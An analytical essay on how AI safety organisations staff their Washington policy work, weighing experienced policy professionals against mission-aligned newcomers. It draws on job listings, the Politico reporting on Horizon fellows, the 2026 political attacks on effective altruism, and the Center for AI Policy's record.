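# Hiring for AI Policy Work in Washington: Experienced Policy Professionals or Newcomers Committed to AI Safety

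## The two kinds of recruit and the reasoning for each

Organisations that want the US government to reduce the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether to staff their Washington work with experienced policy professionals or mission-aligned newcomers. The professionals have spent years in Congress, a federal agency, a campaign or a lobbying firm, and may never have given AI much thought. The newcomers have little or no such background and apply because they believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Many of them come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and that supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety.

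### Who hires, and for what work

Advocacy groups need lobbyists because they try to persuade particular officials to make particular decisions. *Director of Government Affairs*, a 2026 job listing from the bipartisan AI Policy Network, describes the work as building relationships with House leaders and committee staff, organising briefings, watching for when a committee will amend a bill, and drafting the amendment. The job pays $140,000 to $180,000 and requires at least five years in government affairs, lobbying or senior House staff jobs. The listed qualifications do not include concern about AI.

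ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, is looking for a different sort of person to get many of the same meetings. Its *Policy Advisor* listing requires applicants to believe that preventing extinction from superintelligence is among the most important things they could do with their time. Former congressional staffers and people early in their careers may both apply. Most recruits will start on a salary between $90,000 and about $125,000.

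Researchers work out which policies would be good. At an advocacy group, this work stays close to the lobbying. An analyst hired under Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Analyst* listing might brief congressional staff and write a memo on whether to endorse a bill on the same day, and two or three years' experience is welcome but optional. At a think tank such as GovAI, the work is less closely tied to any one vote. GovAI's *Head of US Policy* listing sets no minimum experience for the person who will direct its federal research, but GovAI does want someone who has a record of operating effectively in Washington and can act "without extensive oversight".

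In autumn 2025, Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety policy work (it became Coefficient Giving that November), also advertised for policy advisers with five to ten or more years of experience. Those who made grants would direct $10 million to $30 million in their first year. Its *(Senior) Policy Advisor* listing includes alignment with the funder's general mission of helping others among the ideal candidate's traits, and describes familiarity with AI as preferable but not essential.

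A congressional fellow works in a member's or committee's office for a fixed term, usually on an outside sponsor's money. TechCongress, which places technologists, recruits people with two to six years' experience for *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, and each reports to a senior staffer in the host office. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* explains that ethics rules forbid the office to contribute to the stipend, so the sponsor pays all of it. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists one fellow who covers AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz and another who covers AI and semiconductors for the House select committee on China. Unlike a lobbyist, who argues with such offices from outside, a fellow works for the office and owes the member advice that serves the member.

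### Why Congress depends on outsiders

Congress once employed its own technologists. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (June 2026), it created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and over 23 years the office wrote about 750 reports at the request of committee heads, overseen by a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. By 1995 the office had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million. Congress then cut all of the office's funding as part of a pledge to shrink its own workforce, but never repealed the authorising law, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*.

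Nothing of the same kind has replaced the Office of Technology Assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full substitute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a study by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the existing support agencies and adding a congressional science adviser's office, but did not evaluate reviving the Office of Technology Assessment.

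The staff in members' own offices are generalists. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that most of those who handle AI also cover other subjects. They get technical knowledge from committee staff, who specialise more and write briefings that the personal aides adapt to their member's priorities. The majority party hires most committee staff, so a change of control also changes who the experts are. Recruitment also does little to bring in technical expertise. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), TechCongress's founder described getting a first internship because a parent had worked in the Senate, and said that connections and campaign work remained the main ways in, with no clear entry for technologists.

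Companies fill much of the gap with briefings that favour their own interests. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, on all subjects, compared with $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI together. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, told Transformer that aides now arrive saying their boss wants to do something on AI but has given no other direction. The choice of recruit matters because whoever advises those aides has a good deal of influence over what their bosses end up doing.

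Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to address this from inside Congress by hiring a fellow to work only on AI, in addition to the aide who already covers it. The fellow would serve in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin could find no other House member who had directly recruited personal staff to work only on AI. Moran has introduced a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, but does not sit on the committees that handle major AI legislation and so cannot draw on their experts. Candidates for the fellowship need expertise in any one of AI, policy research or national security, and Hill experience is not a listed requirement.

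### Two questions, four kinds of recruit

Recruits differ in how experienced they are and, separately, in how far they share the employer's concern about AI. Combining these two traits gives four kinds of recruit, and the job listings above fit them roughly as follows.

| | Shares the concern about catastrophic AI risk | Does not particularly share it |
|---|---|---|
| **Several years of policy work** | Experienced and committed. Open Philanthropy comes nearest to seeking this person, though the commitment it wants is to its general mission | The professional of the usual debate. AI Policy Network's requirements would admit them |
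| **Little or none** | The mission-aligned newcomer. ControlAI welcomes them | An ordinary junior recruit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's analyst requirements would admit them |

The debate usually compares experienced professionals who are indifferent to AI risk with newcomers who care about it, leaving out experienced people who care and newcomers who don't. Because the two recruits being compared differ in both experience and commitment, nobody can tell which difference explains why one of them does well or badly. The obvious answer is to hire people who have both, but they are scarce.

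Experience and commitment may also be related. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models a legislature that decides how much discretion to give an official, who decides whether to learn the job thoroughly and whether to stay in it. Only some officials care about policy. Learning the job takes effort, and mastery of one agency's records and procedures is much less useful elsewhere, so learning is worthwhile only for an official who wants to steer policy and has the latitude to do so. In the model's equilibria, nobody who is indifferent to policy becomes an expert, and the experts use their discretion to pursue their own aims.

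If that is right, a veteran with no view on AI is unlikely to be neutral, because they probably care about something else, perhaps farm policy or the success of a party. But the model describes civil servants with secure jobs. Gailmard and Patty acknowledge that people have reason to acquire skills that sell on the open market whatever they believe, and a lobbyist's skills sell well. The argument therefore applies more to agency veterans than to lobbyists.

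### The case for experience

Much of what an experienced lobbyist knows is procedure. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed with the defence bill for fiscal year 2021, authorised $4.8 billion over five years for AI work at the National Science Foundation but didn't provide any of the money. The appropriations committees decide funding separately each year. An advocate who won the authorisation without knowing about this later step would not yet have secured any funding.

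Relationships matter because an aide who covers six subjects cannot check everything and relies on people who have been right before. Leicht (2026), in *The Flood*, an essay on the money about to reach AI safety groups, argues that an organisation can use it well only with time in Washington, tested messages and senior operatives who are already trusted there. Political judgement is harder to define, but it includes knowing which part of a request to give up and when an offer is the best one likely to come.

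Advocates also need trust in both parties, because a Senate bill generally needs 60 votes and someone has to make the case to each side. Americans for Responsible Innovation's 2025 listing, *Director of Government Affairs*, sought someone to help lead outreach to Republicans, and it's hard to see how reading about AI could prepare anyone for that. Leicht adds that a candidate on the unorthodox right might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment. Ties to EA can also damage trust, as press coverage of fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service suggested in 2023.

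However, these assets belong to the professional. A lobbyist needs contacts to last through several more jobs, and so has a reason to shield them from an employer's more awkward requests, for example by mentioning extinction only briefly or not at all. The next job may even be on the other side, since OpenAI also seeks Capitol Hill experience in its listing for a *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs*.

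### The case for commitment

An employer who cannot observe effort has to rely on what the employee wants. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models this. If a project succeeds, the employer gains π and the employee gets personal satisfaction θ. The employer can reward only the result, with a bonus *b*, and the employee's effort equals *b* + θ. If the employer values success more than the employee does, and the employee has no attractive job elsewhere, the best bonus for the employer is (π − θ)/2, which makes effort (π + θ)/2. Each extra unit of personal motivation therefore lowers the best bonus by half a unit and still raises effort by half a unit.

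Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, have reached similar conclusions from practice. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* says that a charity analyst's work is hard to judge from outside. An analyst who doesn't much care may leave out a consideration that makes three months of their work irrelevant. The post raises more concern about grantmaking, because handing out large sums creates so many conflicts of interest. *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement*, which is about animal charities, recommends particular care over misalignment in leadership and in some policy advocacy. It adds that committed staff more readily accept low pay and stay through lean periods.

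Commitment also tends to bring some understanding of the risk. A newcomer who has worried about AI for years can answer an aide's detailed follow-up questions. This advantage may not last, since Open Philanthropy was willing to let experienced people learn the subject after they arrived. ControlAI is betting instead that committed people can quickly learn what the job requires, and it does not ask for a background in AI safety. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI safety or policy work is quicker to learn, which can't be determined from either listing.

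Mission drift is a slower danger. As people who don't share an organisation's original aims join and gain influence, they choose projects and hire colleagues, and the aims shift without anyone deciding to change them. One participant in *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"*, a forum exchange, describes the effect as negligible at first and significant over time. Committed staff would probably resist this drift and be more willing to press positions that lose them friends. ControlAI explicitly wants people who will raise the risk of extinction from AI with a sceptical office.

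However, an employer can observe only what candidates say about their commitment, not the commitment itself. Another participant in the same exchange had wanted Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many EA projects, to hire more outside experts, and listed its major problems to support the case. Outsiders had done better than EA staff in some cases and worse about as often, and a colleague who repeated the exercise also got mixed results. Both people counted only the problems they happened to know about, so their lists show little more than that neither group is always the better choice. The participant who made the first list also usefully distinguished sincerely trying to do the job well from professing to care about the mission, which people sometimes confuse.

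People who are sincerely committed to AI safety can still disagree about how to achieve it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that paired federal safety rules for the most advanced AI with a ban on many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who also wants AI made safe, liked the draft and fears that the reaction will deter politicians from seeking compromises. Staff who all share one theory of how to win may overlook that risk. Besley and Ghatak find the same weakness in their model, where matching employees to a mission raises productivity but makes the organisation conservative and hard to change.

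### How supervision changes the answer

One way to compare the two recruits is to multiply each one's effectiveness by the share of their effort aimed at the employer's goal. In an invented example, the professional has an effectiveness of 10, while the newcomer has an effectiveness of 4 and aims 0.9 of their effort at the goal. The newcomer contributes 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so the professional contributes more only if their own share exceeds 0.36. They could therefore spend more than half their effort on other things and still contribute more than the newcomer.

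That share depends on how easily the employer can check the work. If the task is to get fifteen named House offices to co-sponsor a bill by June, the employer can read the list of co-sponsors. Even a professional who cares nothing about AI has a reputation to keep up, so the share might be 0.8 and the contribution 8. If the task is to spend six months deciding which AI policies deserve support, nobody can easily tell a good answer from a comfortable one. At a share of 0.3, the professional contributes 3, which is less than the newcomer. Washington experience probably also helps less with research. If it makes the professional's full contribution only 6, the share needed to match the newcomer rises from 0.36 to 0.6.

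Lobbying is harder to check than the list of co-sponsors suggests, because the employer wasn't in the room. When a lobbyist reports that a provision has no chance this year, an organisation without any Hill veterans can't tell whether the lobbyist judged the odds well or was reluctant to ask. *Organizational alignment*, a forum post by a manager, recommends hiring the most competent person for most roles but insisting on shared aims for roles with a lot of decision-making power, especially when the organisation's goals are hard to measure. The manager thought that hiring only from EA would have been "fatally limiting" to growth. The post credits much of its thinking to the crypto founder Sam Bankman-Fried, whose later conviction is a reminder that shared aims don't guarantee good conduct.

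The formula treats misdirected effort as wasted, but some of it may do harm. A professional who aims 0.5 of their effort at the goal and 0.2 against it contributes 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3, less than the newcomer. The formula also ignores pay and reputation. Reputation spreads to colleagues, so one newcomer's blunder or one lobbyist's good name affects how offices treat everyone else from the same organisation. The formula also leaves out learning on the job. A newcomer who stays two years and improves from 4 to 7 in that time contributes 6.3, and the professional would then have to aim 0.63 of their effort at the goal to match them. The professional may also come to care about AI in the meantime.

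For a congressional fellow, the goal in the formula has to be the member's. The sponsor pays the fellow, but the member's office directs the work and answers to voters for it. If a fellow puts the sponsor's view of AI risk ahead of the member's priorities, the sponsor would rate the fellow's share as high, but the member would rate it as low.

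## Horizon fellows, the 2023 Politico reports and the cost of the EA label

The tension between what a sponsor wants and what a member of Congress wants became a public controversy in October 2023, when Politico reported on fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people who know AI or biotechnology and pays them while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy provided its first funding, and much of the criticism concerned that funder's ties to effective altruism. In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name, so a connection that was awkward in 2023 may now do an organisation much more harm.

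### How the fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, got the idea from a hiring problem he faced in 2019, when he was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that candidates who knew the technology often had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. Zwetsloot wanted to make the technical candidates less risky to hire.

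Open Philanthropy agreed to a trial and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit to receive the money, so Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship while he ran it. Horizon then became a separate organisation and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

Horizon's recruiting text for the 2027 cohort, included in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes the current process. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test. Those selected train remotely and part-time from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach the offices they would like to work for, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and most receive several offers. The host organisation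 then directs all their work, while Horizon pays a base salary of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows.

Not all of these fellows are junior. Horizon doesn't require policy experience, but it places junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work experience, only at think tanks. Anyone it sends to Congress or an agency in 2027 will therefore normally have a PhD or at least three years of relevant work experience. The senior level, new this year, is for people with at least twelve years of experience. Past fellows have included engineers, doctors, lawyers and historians, so many were probably new to policy but had already worked in other fields. A separate Horizon fellowship places people who already have government or policy experience.

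The 2027 text describes a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, up from more than 85 in Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* notice a year earlier. Those figures are minimums, so they give only a rough idea of a year's intake. That intake may be close to that of TechCongress, which placed 15 fellows in Congress in 2026.

Horizon also reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation that recommends donating to Horizon, put the figure at 100% when the programme had placed just over 50 people. Neither number shows how many would have gone into policy anyway. Zwetsloot selects people for their willingness to live on public-sector pay in the long run, and such a group would probably stay at a high rate even if the fellowship changed nobody's plans.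 Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows, who all said Horizon had influenced their decision, but this is a small sample and all of them had benefited from the programme. If the retention figure is roughly right, it also matters to other employers in Washington, because a fellow who stays for five years becomes an experienced policy professional who understands AI.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the founders of Open Philanthropy, are still the largest identifiable source of Horizon's money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* page, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. Another 58% came through National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage giving accounts for other donors. The filings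 don't include the account holders' names, so the couple's share could be higher. Horizon says it turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. According to fundsforNGOs, it also takes no government or corporate money.

### What Politico reported in October 2023

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found more than a dozen AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including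 RAND and CSET. Bordelon drew on Horizon's website, interviews, a 2022 document about the programme, and photographs showing at least two fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills on subjects where its backers might gain. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where they came from, and compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC setting up a supposedly independent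 foundation to supply offices with foreign policy experts. None of the critics called the fellowship illegal. According to Bordelon, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows on the Hill and in federal agencies.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it was misguided to think that anyone involved was after money. The OpenAI grant was not an equity investment, he said, and Moskovitz pledged to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. This answers the concern about private gain, although the philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. It doesn't answer the other half of Stretton's objection, because a funder that wants laws against catastrophic risk has a policy interest whether or not it owns shares. Zwetsloot's reply addresses that interest more directly. He said that the programme pursues no particular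 policy goals, that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices, and that it now operates independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not say how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

The critics had a fair point about disclosure but overstated it. Horizon published fellows' placements and biographies, so the programme was hardly secret, though someone who met a "Horizon fellow" would have had to look further to find the connection to Open Philanthropy. Later coverage omitted this distinction. Four days after the article appeared, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

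The congressional offices answered that elected members make the decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior aides, and a spokesperson for the House Science Committee said its fellow worked to advance the committee's priorities. Rounds's office did not respond. Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow from OpenAI was helping with the licensing plan, where an answer would have been most useful. Supervision should catch a fellow who ignores instructions, but it is less likely to catch slanted advice, since offices often take these fellows because nobody on the permanent staff knows the subject well.

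Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried about what Congress would neglect. Venkatasubramanian thought legislators would turn to AI once and then move on, and that if they focused on extinction, they would do nothing about biased systems or lost privacy. Raji added that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden only rich companies, not their smaller rivals, and that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees don't share its concern about catastrophe. A RAND spokesperson said analysts can study catastrophic risks alongside other harms. They can, but Venkatasubramanian was worried about legislators' time, which is much scarcer than analysts' time, and nobody in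 the article offered evidence of how legislators were dividing it.

A later Politico report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, suggests that the network's influence was less secure than its critics feared. By then, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign against strict rules. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier, now said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. A newcomer with little to offer beyond conviction would struggle to tell him.

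### Whether the fellows changed policy

Reporting of this kind can establish where fellows work, who pays them and what other people think about it, but it is much weaker evidence that they changed any policy. Bordelon's October article says fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills, but it bases this on the photographs from the Senate forum and an Open Philanthropy web page that lists "drafting legislation" among fellows' duties. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law mainly about semiconductors and research. The committee later hired that fellow full-time.

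Even a detailed record of the fellows' work wouldn't show how much difference they made, because nobody knows what the offices would have done without them. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were Schumer's leads on AI and had good reason to want AI staff with or without the fellowship. A better test would compare their bills with those of similar members who asked for a fellow and didn't get one.

The article's most direct example of persuasion involves Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who was not a Horizon fellow but had worked in the Biden White House. He wrote in an April 2023 email that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 Hill staffers from both parties. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his own fright about the technology. Alstott had both government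 experience and a concern about catastrophe, so we can't tell from this example which mattered more.

### Whether Horizon chose fellows for their beliefs

Much of the criticism assumed that the fellows themselves were worried about existential risk. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening for this, and Zwetsloot said the fellows held a variety of views. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold a particular worldview. Horizon's web page about the fellowship no longer had this language by the time Bordelon looked.

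The document doesn't contradict the denials. A person can be interested in catastrophic risk and conclude that it is small, and promising to consider people with that interest is much weaker than requiring it. But the document wasn't neutral, since applicants who shared the funder's interests could see that they were welcome.

Where Horizon advertises probably does more to select for concern about AI risk than what its application form asks. The EA movement's opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. Another recruiting notice, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose members have discussed AI risk for many years. A programme that advertises there will attract worried applicants without asking about their beliefs. Horizon also recruits through university job boards such as Rutgers's. In 2026 it ran a workshop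 with the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, and according to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), many past participants went on to programmes such as the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Fellows are probably more concerned about catastrophe than technologists in general, though it would take a survey of fellows to show by how much.

### Fellows on technology companies' money

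Seven weeks after the first article, Politico reported on a group of fellows with much weaker links to effective altruism. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had just placed in the Senate. Five had PhDs and two had worked for big technology companies. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, took one each. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the funding. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. He pitched it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, then wrote to friends at the companies to ask for money.

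Stretton objected again, asking how people would feel if Bank of America paid for staff on the Banking Committee. AAAS defended itself much as Horizon had, saying that the donors chose neither the fellows nor the offices. Some experts again worried about neglected harms, fearing that industry-funded staff would distract Congress from rules against biased or inaccurate AI. So most of the case against Horizon was an objection to outside money. It would have applied equally to a veteran lobbyist with no interest in EA who became a fellow paid by Open Philanthropy, but not to a committed effective altruist on an ordinary congressional salary. Only the charge of a shared ideology was specific to EA. Raji had called the network "so homogenous" in its thinking, and therefore better coordinated than its critics. Nobody quoted in the December article described the AAAS fellows that way.

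The programmes are also financially linked. When Bordelon asked about conflicts of interest in October, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS fund congressional fellows too. But Horizon gave $150,000 to the new AAAS programme, and Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* page lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress.

TechCongress tries to avoid conflicts of interest partly through its choice of fellows. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that it takes no corporate money and considers it a red flag when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Screening applicants this way would exclude many newcomers committed to AI safety. It makes fellows easier for an office to trust, but they may know less about AI, the subject where the office most needs help.

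Turnover is a problem for all of these programmes. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Bordelon that technology fellows typically leave Congress within a year or two, so Congress never accumulates much knowledge. According to Moore, about two in three TechCongress fellows want to stay in Congress, but slightly fewer than one in three manage it. This figure isn't comparable with Horizon's 90%, because Horizon counts a job anywhere in policy or government as a success, while Moore was counting only jobs in Congress.

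### The 2026 campaign against effective altruism

In 2023 attacks on the EA network came mainly from academics and ethics watchdogs, but by September 2026 they also came from senior members of the government. Several AI company leaders had just called for slower development, and President Trump responded that fears of AI were a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, recounts that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Trump's adviser David Sacks placed EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth joined the attacks. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was also using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

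People who had disowned the label were also targets. In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe a memo they obtained that was circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The memo says EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, among the builders. Both have said publicly that they are not effective altruists, but the memo relies on their connections, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy.

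Some of the hostility is partisan and cultural, and has little to do with philosophy. Curi and Caputo write that the White House and its allies see Anthropic as full of Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. Hiring a Republican with ten years on the Hill would answer this complaint more convincingly than a statement that the organisation isn't part of EA. Such a hire might help less with Democratic critics. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy".

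It's not clear how much damage the campaign has done. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and they think hostility to AI has grown since the attacks began. Representative Nathaniel Moran, whom Trump has endorsed, was still considering another AI safety bill in October, this one from two Democrats. But Irwin also reports that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to the president. That reluctance would be an obstacle for anyone lobbying on those risks, including people with no past in EA.

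Horizon seems to have had little trouble placing fellows after the 2023 coverage. It reports matching nearly 100% of its fellows with a host, and lists the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, among its alumni's employers. However, those claims date from July 2026, before the campaign began. The matching rate also leaves out refusals, because a fellow still counts as matched if nine offices turn them down and a tenth accepts.

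### Hiring outside EA on the same funder's money

An organisation that depends on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) would avoid some, but not all, of the problems the EA label causes by hiring people with no EA ties. A lobbyist who has never been involved in the movement can truthfully say so, and a reporter will find no EA connection to quote in their biography. That may be enough for a first meeting with a sceptical aide.

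Critics tend to focus on an organisation's funding, though, which a new hire doesn't change. In 2023 RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security all had to defend their independence because they had taken Open Philanthropy's grants, whatever their own researchers believed. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in September 2026, Crozier (2026) investigated who funds the organisations that warn about AI. An advocate without EA ties would still have to explain who pays their salary. Experiments on how congressional staff judge sources are a better guide than headlines to how much the source of funding matters.

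Money from other donors would do more to weaken the charge, but only if outsiders can see who gave it. Horizon has broadened its funding since 2022, but more than half of its recorded grants came through intermediaries that don't name the original donor, which leaves it open to the complaint about disclosure that Skaggs made in 2023. Telling an office at the outset who the funder is would at least mean it doesn't first find out from a journalist.

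The EA label may also make outsiders harder to recruit. A mission-aligned newcomer with friends in EA loses little by taking a job funded by Coefficient Giving. A Republican lobbyist who expects to need the same contacts for another twenty years would risk appearing in the next memo, and so may ask for higher pay or decline the job.

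## What organisations that tried each approach report

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that asked Congress for laws against catastrophic AI risk, hired people with long careers on the Hill and closed in 2025 after about two years. ControlAI has sent staff with little policy experience to brief legislators in several countries, and is now trying to expand. CAIP closed because it ran out of money, and the two groups measured success differently, so their outcomes don't show that newcomers do better.

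### The Center for AI Policy

Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, had degrees in political science and law and had worked on product safety lawsuits, but his only experience in Congress was an internship with a senator. Because he didn't trust himself to be the sole judge of tactics, he hired specialists in government and media relations, each with at least a decade on the Hill, and says he regularly followed their advice.

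The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted these specialists to care about AI risk too. In its 2024 advertisement for a government relations director, it asked for five years of professional experience, including two on Capitol Hill, and a sincere desire to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. We can therefore learn little from its record about professionals who are indifferent to the subject.

CAIP's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and ran eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. They publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors' offices quoted CAIP in press releases. According to a former employee, offices accepted CAIP's edits to three draft bills. The edits widened the powers of a safety office, made safety officials financially independent and gave new authority to agencies able to use it. They are the best evidence that Hill experience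 helped, since an office has to trust outsiders before it rewrites its bill on their advice. But the edits reduce risk only if the bills pass, and the former employee conceded that nobody really knows how much CAIP achieved.

The same former employee blamed the closure partly on CAIP. It had hired too quickly, which put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and left gaps in technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. Funders also held advocacy to a very high standard, because a clumsy campaign could make AI a partisan issue or lead to a bad law that is hard to undo. The former employee had at first blamed funders more, but shifted some of the blame to CAIP after talking to people who knew how funders had reached their decisions.

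CAIP's case doesn't settle whether senior hires work. An employer hiring in a hurry is as likely to put a veteran in the wrong job as a graduate. CAIP's main proposal, a licensing system for advanced AI, might have failed no matter who argued for it, and two years is a short time for a strategy built on relationships. Still, the gaps in technical expertise suggest that Hill experience was not enough for every part of the job.

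### Green-Lowe's census of grantmakers

Green-Lowe thought that funders undervalued groups like CAIP because the funders employed so few people who had done the kind of work those groups do. In 2025 he tested this by reading the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff who appeared to work on AI safety grants at five funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy. Where he could tell which staff handled AI governance, he counted only those.

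Green-Lowe counted people as advocacy experts only if they had the equivalent of several years' full-time work in politics or government after college, including at least one job that involved persuading others to adopt a political position. He didn't count research on AI governance, even at a Washington think tank. He gave half weight to close calls, meaning people with roughly two to four years of advocacy or an unclear record, and a weight of 0.15 to people with about one year's worth of internships and side projects. By these rules, he would probably have been in the lowest group when he started at CAIP.

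| Background | People | Counted as advocacy experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close call | 5 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | | **5** | **19** |

The number of advocacy experts is therefore 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.15 = 5. The number of researchers is 19 because Green-Lowe also gave half weight to the close calls, who had all done significant research, and to three people in the group with minor political experience. The ratio of researchers to advocacy experts is 3.8 to 1.

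That figure depends heavily on the five close calls, which seem to include posts that Longview had not yet filled. Counting all five as advocates would give 7.5 advocates and 16.5 researchers, or 2.2 researchers per advocate, while counting them all as researchers would give 2.5 and 21.5, or 8.6 per advocate. Green-Lowe also counted a few recent graduates as researchers, reasoning that university had shaped most of their experience. Researchers outnumber advocates on any of these counts, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

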